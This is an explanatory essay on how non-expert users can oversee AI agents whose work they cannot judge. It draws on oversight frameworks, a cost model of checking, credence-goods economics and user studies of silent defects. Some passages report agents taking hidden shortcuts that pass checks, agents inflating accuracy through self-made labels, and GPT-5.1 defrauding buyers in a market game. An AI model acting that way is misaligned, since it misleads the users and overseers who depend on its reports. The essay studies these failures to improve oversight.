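# Overseeing an AI agent when the user cannot judge its work

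## What overseeing an AI agent asks of its user

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, a browser or a code runner, with little direction between steps. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex takes a goal stated in a sentence or two, drafts a plan, creates files, runs the code, reads the error messages, revises the plan and returns finished work. Passi and Singh's primer *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, July 2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model turns the goal into a plan and an "action layer" carries it out through tools, memory and outside services.

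Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes, says there is no consensus on what an agent is. It lists only common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal that the user defines. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 definition, which *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts, adds that agents act with limited external control.

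*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task, and points out that people who give an agent a vague instruction also hand over much of the authority to decide how to do it. Passi and Singh call this delegating discretion. For example, someone who asks for a website usually doesn't say where it should store its data, so the agent decides.

Oversight means watching, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system's work. Its most common form is the human in the loop, where a person must review or approve what the system does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several traditions that have since merged. In aviation, a person supervises an automated system to prevent unintended harm. With autonomous weapons, a person must authorise a consequential action. In machine learning, people label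 data or correct outputs, and developers use their responses to train the system further.

An agent's user now oversees the agent while also trying to get their own work done. A user who clicks "allow" on an approval prompt, a request for permission before the agent takes an action, is guarding against harm, authorising the action and perhaps supplying training data. People take on this supervisory role when they subscribe to an agent, without the training that pilots and weapons operators receive for theirs.

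### A booking site that works

Suppose a shop owner who takes appointments by phone asks an agent for a booking site, and the agent delivers one an hour later. The owner books a test appointment. The confirmation email arrives and the slot disappears from the calendar, so the owner puts the web address on the shop door.

But anyone can read the customer database. The page that lists the day's appointments fetches them from an address on the server, and the server sends the records to anyone who requests that address, without checking for a login. A stranger who finds the address can get the customers' names, phone numbers and past visits.

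This is a silent defect, an error that leaves the work looking finished and passing the checks the user sees. The owner would have noticed a crash or a failed test and asked the agent to fix it. The example is invented, but such defects do occur in practice. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines traces (records of an agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons) from agents repairing code, and classifies the security weaknesses that got through. Across the confirmed cases, it finds a theme of "security-compliance decoupling", meaning that code can do what the task and its tests require and still be unsafe.

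### The argument in steps

The shop owner's trouble follows from a short argument.

1. Delegation is worth most to people who cannot do the task themselves.
2. Checking the work takes much of the same skill as doing it.
3. So the people who gain most from an agent are the worst at checking it.

People use AI for work they have no training in. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved tasks outside the user's own occupation. It is less clear whether such people gain the most. In the literature the paper reviews, some studies find that AI helps less experienced workers more, others find larger gains for experts, and a few find that it slows experts down. But a new customer-support worker is only weaker at a job they already hold, while the shop owner cannot build a site at all and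 without the agent would have to pay a developer or keep answering the phone. The premise is most plausible for cases like the shop owner's.

Work on mathematics teaching supports the claim about checking. In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) considers a student who must decide whether a model is the right one, for example whether an exponential or a logistic curve better describes a growth process. The student can't check the answer by substituting it into an equation. Osano argues that checking a model in this way takes about as much skill as building it, and often more, because a plausible mistake is easier to avoid than to spot. Osano also cites research in which undergraduates could do poorly when judging whether a purported proof proved its theorem, and could rely on surface features such as format and symbols.

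A user who is bad at checking an agent's work may not realise it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. A person can feel vigilant and carry out checks without examining the part that matters. In the study, participants working with a coding agent were often highly confident while missing silent defects.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a version of this argument for the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the output depends on human time and experience, which stay scarce. Tasks that are cheap to automate fall in a "safe industrial zone" if they are affordable to verify and in a "runaway risk zone" if they are not. The model is theoretical and describes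 aggregates, but its zones also apply to individual users. The booking site is in the safe zone for a web developer, who can read its access rules. The shop owner would have to hire a developer to verify it, and so pay the fee that using the agent had saved.

### Where the argument can fail

People can check plenty of work that they lack the skill to do, so the weak step in the argument is the claim that checking takes the same skill as doing. Someone who could never solve a sudoku can still confirm a finished one. Osano calls a check bounded if it confirms an answer locally and with little effort, without redoing the work. A student who doesn't know how to find an eigenvector (a vector that a given matrix only stretches or shrinks) can still multiply a proposed one by the matrix and see whether the result is a multiple of the original vector. Where a bounded check exists, Osano accepts that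 a person can safely oversee work they could not have produced.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how far this generalises. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* takes "evaluation is easier than generation" as a working principle. The post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes a similar and perhaps stronger view to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and treats it as the main difference between his picture of AI and its author's.

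Complexity theory only partly supports the principle that checking is easier than generating. For questions with exactly one correct answer, according to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), generating is harder than checking if P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some answers are quick to check but slow to find. When many answers are acceptable, checking can be harder, because the generator needs only one good answer while the checker has to judge borderline ones. Building a website looks more like the second case, since a competent developer picks one safe design they know well, but a checker has to assess whatever design the agent chose.

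The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, makes the same distinction between tasks. A sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, checking someone else's data-processing code takes about as long as writing it, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei considers websites much easier to check than to build, since a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works.

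That is also true of the booking site, which is why the owner feels safe. The owner can confirm that customers can book by trying a few actions, but confirming that strangers cannot read the data would mean ruling out every possible route to the database, and the owner has tried none of them.

The owner can still check for this defect if somebody tells them which address to open in a browser that isn't logged in. The test takes a minute and requires no programming. If names appear on the screen, the database is open. An error message proves much less, since other routes may exist. The owner just doesn't know there is something to ask. The alignment talk makes the related point that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a program but can much more easily judge whether a bug someone points out is real.

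### Goal, method and result

"Checking the agent's work" can mean judging whether the goal is right, the method is sound, or the result is correct. A user may be able to judge one of these but not the others.

The shop owner can judge the goal better than anyone, including whether the shop needs online booking, how long an appointment lasts and whether customers should be able to cancel. The owner can't judge the method, which includes how the site stores records and who can read them. The owner can't judge the result either, but may feel able to because the visible part is easy to inspect. Even the owner's statement of the goal was incomplete, because keeping customers' details private seemed too obvious to include in the instruction.

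A result can also be right when the method is wrong. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose staff test how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare their speed when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's norm was to compute an average for each fly and then average across flies. The agent skipped the per-fly step and used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the final numbers fell within the accepted tolerance and the run passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

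A user who has the right number still has reason to care how the agent got it. In science, the method is part of what makes a result count as evidence. Outside science, the user will probably run the task again, and the same method may give a wrong answer for the next fly or the next month's accounts.

The same laboratory worried about an error that spoils the result while the method looks reasonable. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting the numbering, every label on a video shifts by one frame. The code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible, but each label may describe the wrong moment of the fly's walk. Catching the mistake takes someone who knows both the software and how a walking fly's legs should move.

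### What effective oversight requires

From this fieldwork and earlier research on oversight, Passi and Singh derive four conditions. The table applies them to the booking site.

| Condition | What the user needs | The shop owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | A realistic picture of what the agent can do, how it fails and what its controls do | Has never heard that an agent might leave a database open |
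| Observation | A view of the agent's steps, assumptions and tool use that the user can interpret | Can scroll through the trace, but cannot recognise a missing login check |
| Control | Ways to limit tools and data, require confirmation or forbid actions | Could have forbidden public access to records, but did not know to ask |
| Timely intervention | The chance to pause, redirect, roll back or shut down before errors compound | Can take the site offline at any moment, and sees no reason to |

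Intervention depends on the other conditions, since a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Yet in the products that Passi and Singh observed, developers put most effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. They think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Raw records are no substitute for such an account. In one study they cite, researchers asked a system of five agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and a user would have had to read 7,230 words to audit the answer.

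Specifying more in advance is also demanding. The biologists argued over how much method to write into an agent's instructions. With a sparse prompt, the agent had to make its own assumptions, and in one small experiment it did slightly worse. A detailed prompt cost more to run and could amount to solving the problem for the agent. A non-expert, meaning a user who lacks the skill to judge the task at hand, can hardly write a detailed prompt, because doing so takes the knowledge they turned to the agent for.

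The fruit-fly and prompt examples come from a single laboratory, where specialists test agents as a research project and review the outputs and traces afterwards. They are weak evidence of how often a shop owner's agent goes wrong, but they suggest that the conditions are hard to meet even for people with the relevant skill.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a different list, based on what a person needs in order to reduce a system's risks. The person must have causal power (they can change what the system does or its effects), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation, including the risk and some action that would reduce it), self-control (they can choose that action and follow through) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk).

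The lists overlap a good deal. Knowledge and observation provide epistemic access, while control and intervention are forms of causal power. Passi and Singh have no counterpart to self-control, which an overseer lacks when their mind wanders during a dull shift, or to fitting intentions, which an overseer lacks if they would rather not find a problem. They do make timing a separate condition, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that weakens the others. Passi and Singh also describe knowledge mainly as knowledge of the agent, while epistemic access covers the whole situation. This difference matters for non-experts. An owner who knows nothing about databases but has read that agents sometimes leave them open is better off, because they can ask whether theirs is open.

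Sterz and colleagues do not make competence a separate condition because they take it to mean, roughly, knowing what to do and being able to do it, which their other conditions already cover. They still doubt that someone without the necessary competence can be effective, and they list domain expertise among the things that improve epistemic access. For example, a physician who knows a disease well is more likely to notice that a system has misdiagnosed it.

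By this account the shop owner is close to an ideal overseer. They can shut the site down, nothing impairs their judgement, and they would be horrified to expose their customers. They lack only epistemic access, but without it their oversight fails completely. Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. That would excuse the owner for the open database, at least until somebody tells them about it, though legal duties may still apply. A critic could reply that the owner knew they couldn't check the site and published it anyway.

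## When a check by a non-expert is worth its cost

That criticism assumes that a check would have helped. This depends on how much a check costs and how likely the owner is to find a problem, and a small model can quantify both.

Suppose an agent's work contains a serious error with probability p. The error costs L if the user accepts it, but only r, the cost of redoing the work, if the user catches it. Each check costs c, mostly in time. The detection rate, d, is the share of errors that a check finds, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound work in which the user reports a flaw. Each false alarm also costs r, because the work is redone unnecessarily.

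Someone who never checks loses p·L on average. Someone who always checks pays c every time, pays r for each error caught and each false alarm, and still loses L on each error missed. Subtracting the checker's average cost from p·L gives the net value of checking:

p·d·(L − r) − (1 − p)·f·r − c

In this example, the agent gets one job in ten wrong (p = 0.1), r = $100 and c = $40. The advanced user has d = 0.57 and f = 0.05, and the beginner has d = 0.167 and f = 0.2.

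| | Advanced user, L = $2,000 | Beginner, L = $2,000 | Beginner, L = $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saved by catching errors | $108 | $32 | $332 |
| Lost to false alarms | $4.50 | $18 | $18 |
| Cost of the check | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Net value of checking | about $64 | about −$26 | about $274 |
| Expected loss from missed errors | $86 | $167 | about $1,670 |

The detection rates are the shares of silent defects that advanced and beginner programmers resolved in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The false-alarm rates are assumed, but a beginner who never raised a false alarm would still lose about $8 per check, and an advanced user with the beginner's false-alarm rate would still gain about $50. The beginner's check is worth its cost once an accepted error costs roughly $3,570, compared with $880 for the advanced user. The study's beginners could read and write simple scripts,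 so the shop owner's detection rate is probably lower than theirs.

When $2,000 is at stake, the beginner is better off accepting the work unread, with an expected loss of $200, provided that the agent saves more than that. When $20,000 is at stake, checking is worth its cost but does little to make the work safe. A developer who charged $500 and caught 90% of the errors would then be worth about $1,290 to the same user, ignoring false alarms. With $2,000 at stake, the developer's fee would exceed the losses prevented.

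Accuracy can be a poor measure of whether a check is worth its cost, because it counts a missed error and a false alarm equally. Here a missed error costs $2,000 and a false alarm $100. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring how verifiable an agent's output is by how often the user's judgement agrees with the truth. With the numbers above, the advanced user would score 91%, the beginner 74%, and someone who accepts everything without looking 90%.

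A real user knows few of these numbers, because a non-expert can't easily estimate how often the agent errs in an unfamiliar field or what share of the errors they would notice. The numbers also depend on each other, since a more thorough check may find more errors but take longer. Participants in the programming experiment spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

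The loss L can also fall on people other than the owner. If strangers copy the booking site's database, much of the harm falls on the customers, so an owner who counts only their own losses will check too little. Eisele (2026), in *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise*, makes a similar point using the repair of a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. Eisele argues that how far to trust an agent depends on what the user knows about the task, how much damage a mistake can do, whether the user can recover from it and who else relies on the system.

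### When checking is easier than doing

A non-expert can do much better than the beginner in the table by using a check that takes little effort and targets a particular error. One programming task was to turn a member's charges into a running total, and the planted defect was that the code ignored refunds. The user can expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance is zero. This requires understanding refunds but not Python. Participants resolved the defect in 75% of attempts, compared with 8% for the hardest task in the set.

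If a test like this takes a minute, costs $1, raises no false alarms and catches a quarter of the errors an agent makes, it is worth about $46 at the $2,000 stake. The beginner's general inspection costs 40 times as much, finds fewer errors and loses money. But the choice of test matters, because a participant who entered a cancelled charge instead of a refund would have tested something relevant to billing and learnt nothing about the defect.

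Checking is easier than doing when the user can say what a correct result must look like without knowing how the agent produced it. A hotel booking request, for example, only has to fill in a fixed set of options, which Wang and colleagues contrast with programming. They are discussing how people give instructions, but the fixed options also help with checking, since the traveller can compare the city, dates and price on the confirmation with what they asked for.

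Checking security, as with the booking site, is no easier than building it in. Omissions were the most common type among the 170 confirmed failures in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. A competent developer can add a login check in a few lines, but if one is missing, nothing in the finished work shows where it should be.

Wang and colleagues argue that tests no longer count as independent evidence when the same AI writes both the tests and the code. An agent that didn't think of protecting the records is unlikely to test whether it protected them. Asking the agent to write the tests makes the check take less effort, but the user then also has to judge whether the tests cover what they wanted.

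### Goods that buyers cannot judge

A user who has no practical way to check an agent's work is in the position of a patient or a car owner. Economists classify goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before they pay, and an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them, and used repair services as their typical example.

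The owner of the booking site can inspect its layout before publishing it and will learn within a month whether it cuts down on phone calls. But the security of the customer records is a credence good, meaning that the owner can't judge its quality even after using the site.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, model a market in which the same expert diagnoses the problem and treats it. A customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. The expert finds out, provides a cheap or an expensive treatment, and sends a bill. The expensive treatment fixes both problems, while the cheap one fixes only the minor problem. This gives the expert three ways to cheat:

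- undertreatment, providing the cheap treatment for a major problem
- overtreatment, providing the expensive treatment for a minor problem
- overcharging, providing the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one

The model has two main protections. Under liability, the expert must provide a treatment that solves the problem. Under verifiability, the customer can observe and prove which treatment they received, so the expert can't bill for a different one.

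*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) works through an example with competing, self-interested experts. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the customer, the cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the expensive one 6, and the two problems are equally likely. With neither protection, every expert provides the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. Customers foresee this and will pay only 3, which leaves them an average gain of 2 because the cheap treatment works half the time.

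With liability, the expert's average cost is 4, competition brings the price down to 5, and the customer gains 5. With verifiability, the customer also gains 5. Experts post prices of 3 and 7, which earn them a profit of 1 on either treatment, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one. If the margins were unequal, customers could infer which treatment the expert would favor and would go elsewhere.

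In theory, then, either protection is enough, at least when customers are alike and stay with the expert who diagnosed them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested this with 936 participants, who played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. In some markets buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before (reputation), and in some they could choose among several sellers (competition). Efficiency in the table is the share of possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

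| Protection | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment of major problems | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 84% |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | impossible | 81% |
| Reputation only | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition only | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |

Liability worked, but verifiability on its own did not. Sellers in the verifiability markets hardly ever posted the equal margins the theory predicts, and about 95% of their price pairs made the cheap treatment more profitable. Without liability, buyers traded in 57% of the rounds that followed adequate treatment but only 32% of those that followed undertreatment. They learnt slowly, though, and earned less on average than they would have by staying out of the market. Competition lowered prices and brought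 in more buyers, but did not make sellers treat them properly.

Liability succeeded in the experiment under rules that made undertreatment impossible. Buyers did not have to notice a failure, prove it or sue. The experiment therefore measures the value of perfect enforcement, which no court provides.

*Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) found in a laboratory experiment that letting buyers pay for a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment. Lowering the price led more buyers to seek one but did not reduce overtreatment further.

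### Doctors, mechanics and repair shops

These protections appear to be weaker in real markets than in the laboratory. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28% recommended treatment. At some visits the patient mentioned having uploaded an X-ray to a website where other dentists give advice, but this barely changed the rate, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review, *Credence goods in the literature* (2020).

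*On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar test with computers. Undercover customers took machines with two dead memory modules to 103 German repair shops. When the customer didn't mention another shop, 76% of the shops fixed the computer, at an average price of €189. When the customer said another shop had already looked at it, 74% fixed it, at an average price of €228.

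Both field studies test whether experts behave better when a customer might get a second opinion. The customers never collected two diagnoses and chose between them, so the results are weak evidence about whether a second diagnosis would have informed them better. The threat of a second opinion hardly matters with an agent, which has no sale to lose, but a second look is useful if it finds errors that the first one missed.

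The evidence on reputation is mixed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which a motorist claimed at some garages to be new in town and looking for a regular mechanic, and at others to be about to leave. The prospect of repeat business lowered the diagnosis fee but did not improve the repairs. Public ratings may do more. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers, but letting consumers diagnose the problem themselves did not.

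Liability has practical limits too. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a badly repaired car may run for weeks before it fails, so a useful warranty has to last a while, and in that time the car may break down for unrelated reasons or because the owner neglected it. In medicine, a sound treatment can fail by chance, and a patient can't prove to a court that they are still in pain. Similarly, if the booking site's customer records turn up online a year later, the cause could be the agent's design, a stolen password or a change the owner made since.

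The analogy with doctors and mechanics is weakest when a defect has no visible symptoms. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, customers can tell when the expert has done too little, because the car still doesn't start. They are satisfied in every other case, even when the expert cheated by doing or charging too much. But the owner of the open database is satisfied even though the agent did too little, because the site works.

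Dulleck and colleagues mention a separate line of research on credence goods that fits this case better. Its standard examples are organic food and dolphin-safe tuna, where buyers know what they want but never observe whether they got it. Liability helps them much less, since nobody brings a claim over a defect they don't know about. These buyers need someone to inspect the product or how it was made.

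### Which protections carry over to agents

Much of this literature concerns fraud, while the shop owner's problem is more likely an honest mistake. In the computer repair study, about 26% of the shops failed to fix a fault that an expert should be able to diagnose in ten minutes. Bindra and colleagues blame mainly a lack of skill, and note that almost anyone can open such a shop with little or no specific training. AI agents are not licensed either. But licensing would address skill more than incentives, and the dentists who recommended needless work were trained professionals.

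Customers do not always benefit when experts become more accurate. Baumann and Rasch (2024), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, model experts who can make honest mistakes. In their model, better diagnosis of minor problems may lead to more fraudulent recommendations of major treatments, which can cancel the benefit. That result requires an expert who profits from the larger job. An agent has no such stake, although the company that sells it may, for instance if it charges by usage. Wang and colleagues find that agents' code changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions, which looks like overtreatment. The extra length makes the work harder to check, even if no one intends it.

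An agent with no stake also has no livelihood or professional pride to protect. Some human experts stay honest even when it costs them money. In the laboratory markets with no protections, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in every round. Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, play both seller and buyer. As a seller, it set out to defraud buyers unless it was instructed to care about their welfare or about fairness. Liability solved the problem, as it does with people, but verifiability and reputation had unreliable effects.

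The human buyers in Erlei's earlier experiments were generally less willing to approach an AI seller than a human one when no liability rule protected them. When human sellers could choose their AI's aim and buyers could see the choice, efficiency rose sharply. Human experts can't disclose their motives as reliably. But these models were playing a game with explicit payoffs for cheating. The results apply most directly to agents that sell to a business's customers, and less to one that works for the shop owner. Knowing that an agent has the right aim also wouldn't tell the owner whether it had closed the database.

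Verifiability is easy to provide with an agent, but it helps most users little. The agent's files and trace can document its work more completely than the replaced parts a careful motorist asks a mechanic to show. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that the parts only help a customer who can tell an oil filter from an air filter, and most site owners similarly can't read database access rules. Reputation has a related weakness, because users can only rate an agent on what they see. An agent that leaves a site's database exposed may get five stars until someone finds the security flaw.

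An agent's bad habit, unlike a mechanic's, can affect every user of the product. If an agent tends to leave the same page unprotected, thousands of shops may have the same vulnerability, and an attacker who finds it in one can look for it in the rest. This also changes who should do the checking. Suppose 10,000 owners each face the same risk of a $2,000 loss as in the first example. None of them should pay a developer $500 to inspect a site. But if the errors in their sites take the same form, a single investigation that uncovered half of the errors before the owners published their sites would save the group about $950,000, so it would be worth doing even if it cost several hundred thousand dollars.

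## Which errors non-experts miss in controlled studies

How much such an investigation would save depends on which errors the owners would have found themselves. To measure that, researchers need work whose errors they already know. They can plant errors in the work or list the flaws in a model's own output, then see which ones users notice.

Dissanayake and colleagues planted the errors in their October 2026 experiment, in which 36 people with at least basic Python used a coding agent on six small jobs of the kind a gym's software might need. The agent's code was correct in two jobs, contained a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in the other two, for example by crashing or failing a test. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Each job had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and they were warned in the instructions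 that these checks covered only basic functionality.

### Silent defects and visible failures

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, which is unsurprising because each failed check came with a comment describing the problem, and nobody could hand in a job until its checks passed. But they resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects.

| Job | Silent defect | What exposes it | Resolved |
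| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge overlapping class times | Joins classes that run back to back | One class that starts as another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from every class after their first | One member checked into two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading in the file, not the latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 |
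| Order the waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the file | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" from "hiit" in the last step | The same tag in capitals and small letters | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Testing with a few made-up entries, as in the refund test described earlier, would expose any of these defects. The share resolved still varied widely, a spread that had not appeared in the researchers' pilot sessions. If people who plant a defect can't tell beforehand whether users will find it, the designers of an agent for the general public probably can't either.

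Beginners in Python resolved 16.7% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1%. But only six participants were beginners, and their rate amounts to about two catches in twelve attempts. In the earlier cost example, one more catch would have lowered the stake at which a beginner's check pays off from about $3,570 to about $2,420, and one fewer would have raised it to about $7,060. The experiment therefore supports the claim that beginners catch fewer defects, but gives only a rough estimate of how many fewer.

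People who often handed multi-step jobs to AI did not resolve measurably more defects than people who rarely did, which suggests that practice in delegating is a poor substitute for knowing the subject.

The overall rate of 39% probably overstates how many silent defects an unsuspecting user would resolve. Participants did the jobs in two rounds and saw their results after the first. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before that feedback and 18 of 35 after it. One participant had felt sure of all three jobs but failed one, concluded that there might be a trap, and checked more thoroughly. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, but the first-round rate of 28% is closer to what to expect from someone with no particular reason to look for a defect.

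A visible failure might also make people more alert to silent defects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a job with correct code came in between. The gap remained after adjusting for job difficulty, which suggests that the alertness fades after a single success. However, the 11 cases came from only six people. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure still resolved about 39%, not far below the half resolved directly after a failure. By the second round, everyone had already seen a visible failure, so that round had no comparison group that hadn't.

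### Where a check breaks down

Hardly anyone skipped checking. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, and the 43 misses break down as follows:

- In 29, the participant examined nothing specific to the job. Six of these relied on the compulsory checks alone, and in the other 23 the participant did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code.
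- In five, the participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In five, the participant produced output that exposed the defect and did not recognise it.
- In four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Most of the difficulty lay in producing the right evidence. Participants who produced it resolved the defect in 26 of 35 attempts, compared with 2 of 36 for those who did not.

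One participant who succeeded noticed that the example supplied for the tags task never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters. They tried a mixture, and the code failed. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, which left the agent to decide which cases counted.

The improvement in the second round also supports this. Participants ran extra checks in about 91% of attempts in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 54% of attempts in the second, up from 31% in the first.

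### Label leakage in a staff-attrition model

Ma and colleagues chose a main task that agents get wrong by default, so they didn't need to plant an error. In their October 2026 study, 20 professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave. They used GitHub Copilot's agent mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a hiring test for data scientists, which gave candidates several days and no AI.

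To learn who leaves, a model needs examples of people who left and people who stayed. Data scientists call the recorded answer the label. The dataset described employees' working habits but did not record who had left, and the task brief said so. An agent that receives the brief and nothing else tends to proceed roughly like this:

1. It picks plausible signs that someone is about to leave, say long evening hours and little contact with colleagues.
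2. It turns them into a rule. For example, anyone with more than ten evening hours and less than five hours of collaboration a week counts as having left.
3. It applies the rule to every employee, which fills in the missing label.
4. It trains a model to predict the label from the employees' habits, including evening hours and collaboration.
5. It tests the model on employees it had held back, and reports an accuracy above 90%.

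This is label leakage. The agent made the labels from information that the model also receives, so the model only relearned the rule in step 2. Testing on held-back employees, normally a good safeguard, doesn't catch this because the same rule produced their labels. If the agent had reversed the rule, so that people with short evenings counted as leavers, the model would have scored about as well. The accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model can predict who leaves.

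A competent analyst could exclude the variables used in the rule from the model's inputs, or use data from earlier weeks to predict a label from a later week. Even then, the analyst would have to tell the manager that the prototype contains no evidence about real departures.

Of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model, 11 handed in a notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) with label leakage, and none of the 11 noticed it. Seven of them rated themselves as novices in data science and four as experts. The two participants who did notice the problem were both data scientists. The language model that helped to grade the notebooks also sometimes missed leakage, and the researchers had to correct its scores.

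Novices' notebooks were on average about 15 percentage points more complete than experts'. Experts did somewhat better on validity, a score for sound treatment of the missing label, the model and its evaluation (59% against 50%). The gap was widest in understanding, where experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. The researchers measured understanding by asking participants what their model was, what label and inputs it used, and whether they saw the missing label and the leakage. Five of the twelve novices and three of the eight experts couldn't say whether the dataset recorded who had left, although the brief had told them.

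Participants who understood the work better tended to complete less of it. The seven with the highest understanding scores completed 30% of the notebook on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whom the researchers could score. One of the data scientists who noticed the leakage answered every question about understanding correctly but handed in a notebook that was one-eighth complete. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero on understanding, and a manager who saw only the notebooks would have preferred their work to the data scientist's.

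Expertise didn't guarantee understanding either. Three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them, a data scientist, passed the work to three subagents (agents that each do part of the job) and ran out of time before reviewing their output.

The study had 20 participants, all from one company, so these gaps could be larger or smaller elsewhere, and Ma and colleagues treat them as hypotheses for larger studies. The half-hour limit probably made participants sacrifice more understanding to finish than they would have with a week. But more time wouldn't necessarily have exposed the leakage, because a novice who doesn't know that a label can leak has no reason to look for it.

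A non-expert could still usefully ask where the answers used to score the model came from. If the agent replies that it generated them from employees' working patterns, a manager who has never trained a model can see that they weren't based on real departures. But as with the address of the customer database, someone has to suggest the question to the manager.

### Flaws that business users overlooked

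People might do better with flaws that common sense or knowledge of their own trade can reveal than with label leakage, which is a technical mistake. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested ten marketing and sales professionals who had never worked in programming or data science. Each read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional TV company. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, wrote and ran the code, then described its methods and results in plain language. The researchers corrected the descriptions where necessary and hid the code, so participants judged only the approach.

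The study conditions encouraged participants to be sceptical. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before looking for shortcomings, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

The ten participants found 79 real flaws, 72% of which involved technical content. But many were found by only one participant, no flaw was spotted consistently, and every participant missed some that could lead directly to a bad decision. For instance, when the AI had to work out how to maximise sales, it considered only levels of spending and other factors within the range the company had already tried. None of the ten objected, even though spending more on advertising than before is an obvious idea in marketing. Most also failed to mention holidays or seasons when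 the AI explained sudden peaks in sales.

People were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. When the AI's job was to add variables that might help predict sales, nobody named a variable it should have included but didn't. The missing login check on the booking site is the same kind of flaw, and it is even harder to spot because the shop owner sees no description of the method.

Some of the criticism was mistaken. One participant thought a model should have more data for testing than for training, the reverse of normal practice. Virk and Liu don't count these false alarms. Dissanayake and colleagues gave every participant two jobs with correct code but don't report a false-alarm rate either, so neither study provides figures to replace the assumed rates in the cost example.

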